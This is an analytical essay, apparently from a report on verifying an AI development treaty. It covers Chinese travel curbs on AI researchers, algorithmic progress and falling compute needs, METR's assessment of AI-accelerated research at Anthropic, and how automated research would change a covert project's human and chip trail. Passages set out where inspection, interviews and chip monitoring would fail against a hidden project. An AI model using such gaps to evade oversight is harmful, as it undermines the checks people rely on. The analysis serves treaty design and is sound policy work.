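Since early 2025 China has made it harder for foreigners to meet its AI specialists. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities feared leading researchers and entrepreneurs might disclose secrets abroad or that another country might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who travelled anyway had to report their contacts in detail when they returned, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. DeepSeek employees who worked on models reportedly had to surrender their passports, but it was unclear whether the company or the state had ordered this, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

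The advice became a permit system in 2026. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported in May that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. Nusca (2026) points out in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that China had long held the passports of academics and managers of state companies, but that applying controls to private AI firms was new. Officials choose people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) summarises that report in *怕都跑去美國？*, on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, and adds that the rules are not a blanket ban and that Beijing plans to extend them to more people.

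Formal law has moved the same way. Under rules that took effect on 15 September, China can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that these bans have no fixed time limit and that the authorities may keep a ban secret from the person concerned where national security is involved. A political scientist told AFP that outsiders will learn how broadly China applies the rules only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that in October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. If those controls become law, a researcher who explained a training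 method to foreign colleagues might risk an exit ban.

Fear of losing technology is enough to explain these measures, particularly after Meta bought Manus, a start-up founded in China, and the authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving. The measures therefore don't suggest that China is running a covert project, but they do weaken several signals that a verifier might use. When most leading researchers attended foreign conferences, a verifier had reason to ask why a specialist had stopped coming. Now the most likely explanation is that the specialist didn't get a permit. Case officers also have fewer chances to approach Chinese researchers abroad, and foreign colleagues hear less of the casual talk that might reveal a change of job.

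The limits on researchers' families may harm verification more than the limits on the researchers. The Scher draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which helps little if the family can't leave. Researchers would also need China's permission to attend interviews on neutral ground. A treaty could require China to grant it to anyone the verifiers named, so that a refusal would be a warning sign. Without that requirement, a refusal would look like ordinary policy.

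The restrictions might also help a verifier. To decide who needs a permit, Chinese officials must keep a list of the people they consider most important, which is roughly the list a treaty agency would want. China would presumably be reluctant to share it, but would not have to compile one from scratch. The policy has also annoyed the people it covers, and some of them may well have described it to Bloomberg. Bloomberg suggests the policy may push ambitious engineers to go abroad before they become important enough to need permission. If many do, China's pool will grow more slowly, and more people outside the country will know who works there and on what.

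Chinese investment rules have also restricted sending technical staff across borders since July, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. This would make it harder for a country like the United Arab Emirates to borrow a Chinese team without Beijing's knowledge. If Beijing did know about the project, it could still choose not to tell anyone.

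## How falling compute needs enlarge the pool for a fixed capability

A small project to reproduce an older model gets easier to staff every year, partly because it needs less compute. Developers keep improving training methods and data, which later teams can use to reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will take C/gᵗ FLOP after t years.

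According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first publicly known model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would need about 3.2 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With g = 3, three years of progress divides the requirement by 27, to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same cluster could finish the run in about 43 days.

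*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes g = 3 as the current rate, but progress may now be much faster. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains each year. With g = 10, the requirement falls to 10²³ FLOP after three years, and the cluster needs only 28 hours to meet it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower average of 2.1 for 2012 to 2023.

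The table applies all three rates to the 10²⁶ FLOP run. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that the Scher draft leaves unmonitored, and 10²⁴ FLOP is the draft's cap on training.

| Yearly factor g | FLOP needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s | Years until the run fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 125 days | 21 years | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 43 days | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
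| 10 | 10²³ | 28 hours | 72 days | 2.0 |

Training cost falls in proportion to compute. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, the original run costs about $56 million. Matching its capability three years later costs about $2 million if g = 3 and $56,000 if g = 10. A university could afford $2 million, and a well-paid engineer could afford $56,000. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. Barnett cites an estimate that training performance per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

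These times and costs are optimistic, because 10¹⁵ operations a second is slightly more than an H100 can do at 16-bit precision. Ai2 got only about 3 × 10¹⁴ from each GPU when it pretrained Olmo 3. At that speed, the times and costs would be about three times as high.

The run also becomes easier to manage as it needs fewer chips. Without algorithmic progress, a developer would need 27,000 H100s to finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 43 days, and no public training log covers a cluster that large. The developer would have to find people who had already kept thousands of chips working together, and most of them work for a few companies. If progress cuts the requirement to a thousand chips, the cluster is about the size of the one Ai2 used for Olmo 3, whose code and settings anyone can download. If it falls to sixteen, the chips fit in two ordinary servers, which one competent engineer can run.

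Falling compute needs make a verifier's job harder in two ways, because more people can do the work and each project needs fewer of them. Rare skills, by contrast, help the verifier in one of these ways and hurt in the other. A project that needs less compute also needs fewer electricians, suppliers and data-centre staff who might wonder what the machines are for.

### Fixed thresholds and the moving frontier

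Falling compute needs do not mean that more people can match the best current model, because leading developers use the same improved methods and also buy more chips. Epoch AI's central projection is that the compute used in the largest training run will grow by a factor of 4.6 each year, which would take it from 10²⁶ FLOP to almost 10²⁸ in three years. By then, the 1,000 H100s that could reproduce the old model in 43 days would need about 300 years for a run of that size.

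Forecasts of model counts show the same difference. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. But for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, its median forecast stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It estimates the size of the largest future run from trends in spending, chip performance and training time, then assumes that other developers' runs will spread out below the largest one much as they have in the past. The 2030 figure drops to 61 if spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, and rises to 528 if that spending reaches $1 trillion.

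Both forecasts use fixed compute thresholds, so they understate how many developers will be able to reach a fixed capability. If the compute needed falls threefold each year (g = 3), a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 takes 10²⁵ about two years later. From then on, the relevant forecast is the one for 10²⁵ FLOP, which in Kumar and Manning's figures is about twice the forecast for 10²⁶.

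On the other hand, there are far fewer developers than models. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models that it believed were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They came from only 12 developers, and 19 of the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If the same ratio held, 200 models would mean roughly 70 developers. A verifier could put people inside 70 known companies, though it would be a large programme.

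Smaller models are much harder to count. Epoch AI's projections cover only notable models, such as those that are widely used or cited. It knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2025 but considered only 156 of them notable. Developers may have trained others without announcing them, as a covert project would.

### How fast requirements fall

The best-known value of g comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024. They estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They gave the annual factor as 2.83, although a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years works out to about 2.5. Their estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only the period before reasoning models appeared.

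Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced that gain. They took a small modern language model, removed improvements such as newer activation functions and optimisers, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network language models used before today's standard, the Transformer. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

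Most of the missing gain appears only in large runs. When they trained both architectures at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. The trend gives an advantage of about 350 times when extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023. They also counted a better balance between model size and quantity of data, which saves more compute as runs grow. Their total gain for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360 times, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

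That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on how best to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. But if they are roughly right, the formula C/gᵗ with a constant g understates the compute that small projects need. Each year's improvements apply to a run that earlier improvements have already made smaller, so they reduce compute by a smaller factor than they would at the frontier. In Davidson's invented example, one technique reduces compute by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 at 10²⁰.

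The rumoured tenfold gains need a similar correction. Davidson guesses that a company calculates such figures by estimating how much compute its old methods would have needed to match its newest model. The newest model used more compute, which makes any method that works best at scale look better. In another invented example, holding compute at the previous year's level cuts the gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. Davidson considers this bias modest when a company measures its progress every few months. It would be larger for a covert project using the new methods on a much smaller cluster.

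*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides a figure that fits outsiders better, because it used only public recipes and datasets. Patel and Han combined one recipe and one dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

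This suggests a lower g than most forecasts use, but the gain comes from datasets that anyone can download. A new team can use them without knowing how their makers chose what to keep. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. They also think better architectures were valuable mainly because they let developers train on huge clusters without the run breaking down, a problem that small projects don't have.

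All of these figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o only 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models that predicted text equally well before post-training, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models.

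The g that matters for a finished system is therefore probably higher than the pretraining studies suggest. For a project that uses public methods, a g between 2 and 4 a year seems a reasonable guess. A leading company's g may be considerably higher, but its methods help a covert project only if someone publishes them, steals them or takes them to a new job.

### The 2026 jump in pretraining loss

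Since November 2026, outsiders have been able to see some of the leaders' private progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, which measures how well each model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

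Multiplying g by seven would be a mistake because this curve combines the reductions in loss from more compute with those from better methods. It also follows a company's best models over time, so it measures progress at the frontier rather than the compute needed for a fixed capability.

OpenAI may also have been catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user recalls that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years and that its president described the model of March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. A company in that position would also have a lot of unused computing power. This explanation fits the earlier data, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. METR's two slopes imply an average fall of a little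 under 0.05 a year since 2022, which is about twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen code is small. General capability scores do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis for this gap is that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found in April that three of four capability measures were rising faster than before, and attributed this to reasoning models.

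Frontier progress has very likely sped up, perhaps partly because AI systems now help with the research. Faster private progress at first widens the gap between the leaders and everyone else, which makes the leaders' staff more important to a verifier. But open-weight developers have been two to seven months behind, so the pool of experts who can build this year's capabilities may not stay small for long.

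### Ideas that need only a few chips

To see how much compute it takes to find better methods, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, which is the finding Scher cites. A separate limit on total operations, equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, would also have ruled out only about half.

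The Transformer was one of the innovations that needed little compute. Its inventors at Google used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips of the time, and one H100 running at 10¹⁵ operations a second could repeat that work in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training between machines, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

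Such work needs more compute and hardware each year. Excluding the nine, the compute used for a new innovation has grown by about 2.5 times a year, and the hardware needed has roughly doubled. If those trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the Scher draft's full cap.

Published papers leave out failed experiments, so researchers must have used more compute than Barnett could count. But they could probably have managed with less, so the figures are not the minimum needed. Barnett also could not include the private methods of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or anything in post-training.

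Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that progress towards human-level AI depends mostly on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He thinks they could discover a basic approach to machine learning that is different from today's language models and far more efficient. Once that approach was known and developed, he expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch. Rules for a few companies with enormous data centres would then miss nearly all of the actors capable of doing so.

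The usual reply is that someone still has to test the idea at scale. Scher notes that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues add that a valuable method may look unremarkable, or even harmful, until someone tries it on a large run. So researchers without a large cluster could not tell which of their ideas was important. Building one would take more people and more chips, which would make the project easier to find.

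The Transformer is evidence for both sides. A handful of people invented it on one machine and published it, and the whole industry switched to it within a few years, much as Byrnes would expect. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its value appeared only when other people applied far more compute to it.

However, the reply works less well against the paradigm that Byrnes has in mind, because a method that truly needs little compute needs only a small test at full size. The disagreement is about whether such a method exists, and measurements of language models cannot settle that. The record so far gives some reason for doubt. Patel and Han found less than a twofold gain a year at small scale, mostly from data, even though thousands of researchers were looking for improvements. But nearly all of those researchers were improving the same type of model, so their results provide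 little evidence about an approach that nobody has tried.

If Byrnes is right, a verifier would have very little time to act. It could hardly know whom to watch before the discovery, and after publication there would be too many capable groups to watch. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, so chip monitoring would probably miss the work. Any warning would have to come from someone who knew about the discovery and reported it before it spread.

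### What a halt on research would change

A limit on training runs or on finished models does not stop algorithmic progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to propose common limits that developers would agree not to pass until they could better understand and monitor their models. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so models could become more capable without passing the limit. Lorica notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find ways of reaching the limit with less compute. If the frontier stood still while g stayed at 3, more groups could reach it every year.

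Researchers disagree about how much limiting compute would slow the search for better methods. Barnett thinks compute caps alone are unlikely to slow it dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow it substantially. They differ partly because Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one saves, and a few that work best at large scale account for most of their total. Researchers limited to eight H100s might therefore keep finding half as many ideas but lose most of the benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow, although METR sees no such bottleneck ahead at Anthropic.

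Barnett adds that researchers who are short of compute would probably look for methods that take little compute to develop and work well in small training runs. Progress might be slower overall, but more of it would help a small covert project.

This is why Scher argues that a lasting halt must cover algorithms and data as well as chips. If progress is proportional to research effort and a ban left 10 per cent of that effort (the top of Scher's guessed range), a g of 3 would fall to about 1.12. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would then take about 42 years to fit under the cap, instead of about four. With an original g of 10, it would take 20 years instead of two. The longer times are probably overestimates, because a smaller field would pursue the most promising ideas first and duplicate less work. The calculation also assumes that people still supply most of the effort.

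A research ban would help people-based verification mainly by keeping the frontier difficult to reach. If reaching it still took tens of thousands of chips, a covert project would still need specialists in running them, and a list of those specialists would stay useful for longer. The ban would also change who benefits from new ideas. A published improvement reduces the compute that everyone needs, but an improvement that a covert project kept secret would help only that project. It could then manage with fewer staff, while the number of outsiders able to do the same work would not grow.

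But no ban can take back methods that are already public. A ban on algorithmic research alone also wouldn't stop chips from getting cheaper. At 1.3 times a year, the cost of a fixed run would fall about 14-fold in ten years even without better methods, so governments would have to restrict chip research too. The date of the agreement also matters a good deal, because with g = 3, the requirement falls to a third of its previous level for each year the halt is delayed.

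## Whether AI that does AI research will shrink the human trail

AI systems now write code, run experiments and interpret results at the companies that develop them. This could affect people-based verification in three ways. AI may make experts more productive, so that a project needs fewer of them. It may let people with no frontier experience do expert work, so that a verifier has more people to watch. Or it may replace human researchers, leaving a project with chips, a few managers and very little human trail. Experts have clearly become more productive. There is less evidence that newcomers can do expert work, and the leading companies still depend on their researchers.

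### Fewer experts for the same work

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen staff interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

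The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

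METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it by a further factor of about 1.7.

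That share may be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, since otherwise they couldn't test their extra ideas. Taking this into account, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

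progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how the acceleration affects team size. To raise progress 1.7-fold through labour alone, researchers would have to produce about 2.5 times as much as before. If research compute grew as fast as their output, they would have to produce only 1.7 times as much. With those gains, a project that once needed 150 experienced people might need only 60 to 90. But it would also need AI models and a computing budget comparable to Anthropic's, and even a small team has to cover every specialism.

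Kwa (2026), who works at METR, reaches a similar figure from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't amount to eight times as much research. If research output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, it would double. Kwa tried several economic models, and each gave a more than twofold gain per researcher. Kwa assumes in these models that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, which may not be true of code written by AI. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

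Anthropic's own account has changed quickly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's explanation of the earlier jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. In a public document in August 2026, it said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible in a private version of the document, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

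In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers speed-ups the company expects as well as those it has observed. Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The filing is therefore a forecast by a company that knows its own research well, and it provides little evidence of how many researchers Anthropic needs today.

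Outsiders cannot check much of METR's work either. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster.

The assessment also suggests how much a treaty inspector could learn. METR had interviews, internal records and a cooperative company, but it still could not narrow the acceleration much beyond a range of 1.3 to 3. An inspector trying to find out how much of a laboratory's research still depended on people would have similar trouble. Asking the staff might not settle it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of how employees used its models and considered the results weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging such effects. Independence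 would also be difficult, because inspectors who know enough about frontier research to question its staff will often have friends or possible employers among them. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

### What software rewrites and hiring suggest

Large software projects show team size more directly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes how GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. One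 engineer drove most of the work, put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

If that team had six members, the engineer did six to twelve person-years of work in less than four months. The true saving is smaller, because a team supported the engineer. Both projects also started from a working program, so the AI system had a complete example of what the new version should do and a way to test the result. Sumner created Bun and knew it thoroughly. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner isn't a neutral judge of what Claude can do.

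A project to reproduce an older AI model would also have a finished example to work from, and AI might let the project use considerably fewer engineers. A team trying to advance the frontier has no such example and has to judge which ideas deserve a large experiment. Neither rewrite tested that kind of judgement.

The leading companies still seem to be adding researchers. Anthropic's total workforce grew more than fivefold in under two years, and although its research staff may have grown more slowly, the headcounts show no sign that the number of researchers is falling.

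Rising headcounts don't show that a small team would fail. A company in a commercial race hires anyone who adds enough to justify the salary, and AI may make each new researcher more valuable by letting them run more experiments. A government that cared more about secrecy than speed might hire far fewer people and accept slower progress.

### Newcomers with expert help

Higher productivity reduces the number of project staff without adding anyone to the expert pool. The pool grows only if AI lets people do work they could not do before, and METR's findings provide little evidence on whether it does. Anthropic's researchers already know which experiments are worth running and can often tell when an AI system has made a mistake.

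The best evidence on newcomers comes from tests in which AI agents worked without an expert beside them. Singularity-Bench showed that the best agent could improve on a published pretraining recipe at small scale, and other agents have reliably carried post-training from data preparation to a finished model. Someone with modest technical knowledge could presumably have started the same agents and got much the same results. Such tools are also becoming easy to get. Scher cites ml-intern, an agent published by Hugging Face staff in 2026 that does machine-learning research and writes the code for it.

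AI could give a beginner some of the tacit knowledge that used to come only from experienced colleagues. For instance, an agent with access to the public training logs can suggest likely causes when a large run does worse than expected. It may be less helpful with faults that appear only on the biggest clusters, which those logs don't cover. A beginner may also follow bad advice for longer than an expert would, which can waste weeks of computing time on a large run.

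A direct test would give a large cluster and a strong AI system to software engineers who have no experience training models, then compare them with a veteran team. Until someone publishes such a test at the scale of thousands of chips, the size of this effect is a guess, but it need not be large to cause trouble for a verifier. Luan thought beginners needed three or four years. If AI cut that to one, a list of experts would go out of date much sooner, and the people missing from it would mostly be ordinary engineers whose job changes attract no attention.

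A covert project that replaced 50 veterans with 50 software engineers would be harder to find by tracking employment, but it would have just as many potential whistleblowers.

### When a project needs only compute

If AI replaced the researchers, a project would also lose most of its potential whistleblowers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an international agreement takes effect. He argues that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until AI becomes good enough at it, and only compute after that. A government with enough chips could then run many copies of one AI system that can do the research, and would not need to recruit specialists from a rival or train its own.

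Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that it might soon be able to.

Scher sees advantages and disadvantages for verification. AI workers are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person. An inspector could have software read every instruction an AI worker receives and everything it writes, which few democracies would allow for human researchers.

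But this advantage exists only where the inspector has access. On declared chips, automated monitoring may work better than interviews did, provided users can't disguise forbidden research. A covert project runs its AI workers on chips the inspector doesn't know about, so the lack of objections to monitoring doesn't help there. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge in verifying a research ban. Running AI models takes relatively few chips, so monitoring would have to cover nearly all of the relevant clusters to rule out hidden research.

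*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* goes further and argues that an AI workforce could keep secrets better than a human one, because AI workers do not go home and their employer can record everything they do. It also predicts that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of them. The essay is mainly about companies, and it concedes that a company would find it hard to hide huge data centres, do without customers and investors, and keep foreign intelligence agencies from finding out. A state could pay for a covert project itself, so it would not need investors, but it would still have to hide the data centres and keep the project from foreign agencies. How hard that would be depends on how much computing the research takes.

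### Does compute limit automated research?

If automated researchers can make good progress with a few dozen chips, a project could fit in an ordinary office and hardly anyone outside it would notice. If they need tens of thousands, the project also needs builders, operators, suppliers and a lot of electricity. Researchers have debated how many chips are needed mainly to predict how fast automated AI research could go, but the answer matters just as much for the human trail.

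The argument is about how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. A standard formula from economics expresses it as

P = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P is the rate of progress, L is research labour and C is research compute, all measured relative to their starting levels. The number ρ describes how easily labour and compute replace each other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can raise progress to only 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting rate. That limit is 2 when ρ is −1, about 5.7 when ρ is −0.4 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero or more, there is no limit.

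In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this relationship with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their basic model, labour and compute appeared to replace each other fairly easily. When they allowed for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the same data suggested that the two are complements, so more labour would achieve little without more compute. Having data from only four companies makes it hard to tell which model is right.

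Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), doubts that compute would stop automated research at an early stage. Most economic estimates of ρ come from industries where the ratio of workers to equipment changed only modestly, so they may not apply when labour becomes thousands of times more plentiful. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop failing ones sooner. Algorithmic progress also continued in past years even though the largest training runs grew so fast that companies could run fewer experiments near that size.

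The main objection to Davidson's view is that Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods show their benefits only in large runs. This would hold back AIs doing research on a small cluster as much as human researchers. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic's recent acceleration from continuing over the next year, but this doesn't settle the matter, because Anthropic can keep buying chips and a covert project might not be able to.

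The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published *Plan A* in July 2026 alongside a proposal for a slowdown agreed by the United States and China. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in capability driven by AI research, six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The group says this modelling is central to any estimate of how well compute limits would work, and that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

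As a rough check, Greenblatt's formula implies that a tenfold cut in compute makes progress 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times slower if the number of human researchers stays fixed. But AI researchers also run on chips, so a project with a tenth of the chips for experiments probably has only a tenth of the AI labour too. In that case progress becomes ten times slower, because the formula's exponents on compute and labour add up to one. The table extends this to a hundredfold cut, assuming that the second tenfold cut has the same effect as the first.

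| Who does the research | Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Slowdown with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of people | 2.8 times | 7.9 times |
| AI Futures Project's central estimate | 6 times | 36 times |
| AI systems whose number falls with compute | 10 times | 100 times |

Under these assumptions, automation makes a project depend less on people and more on chips. Interviews and employment records would be much less useful to a verifier, but chip monitoring would restrain a covert project more than it does now.

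The number of chips a covert project might have is also uncertain. An AI Futures Project post, as quoted by its readers, estimates that a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before an agreement could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. If a project with a hundredth of an open rival's compute progressed 36 times more slowly, which is the central estimate, it would need three years to match one month of its rival's progress.

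That would be a severe handicap in a race, but a covert project might have no competitors after a halt. Even if it improved 36 times more slowly than today's leaders, it would gradually pull ahead of everyone who had stopped. It could also reproduce existing models quickly. The group's median estimate of the hidden compute in its scenario was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 hours. Limited compute is therefore a much better safeguard against a covert project overtaking the frontier than against one matching an old model.

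### The trail that automation would leave

Even a fully automated project would need people to order it, pay for it, set its goals and decide what to do with the results. There might be only a handful, chosen for loyalty, but each would probably know much more about the project's purpose than an engineer in a large laboratory does, because a small staff is harder to compartmentalize. A defector could therefore describe nearly everything. Inspectors would first have to reach that person, and a list of AI specialists might not help, since the managers could be officials or military officers.

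Tracing the chips would lead investigators to more witnesses. If the 1.5 million H100-equivalents were actual H100s, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, they would draw roughly two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power for the same work, but somebody would still have to install, cool and repair them. *Introducing Plan A* describes how governments could trace chips through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, and cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Investigators would also learn from those records which buyers, shippers and data-centre employees to interview.

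Staff in a declared data centre could report very little. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a data centre running AI researchers looks very similar to one serving ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to rely on monitoring the chips. A project that could make progress on eight H100s would have no separate data-centre staff.

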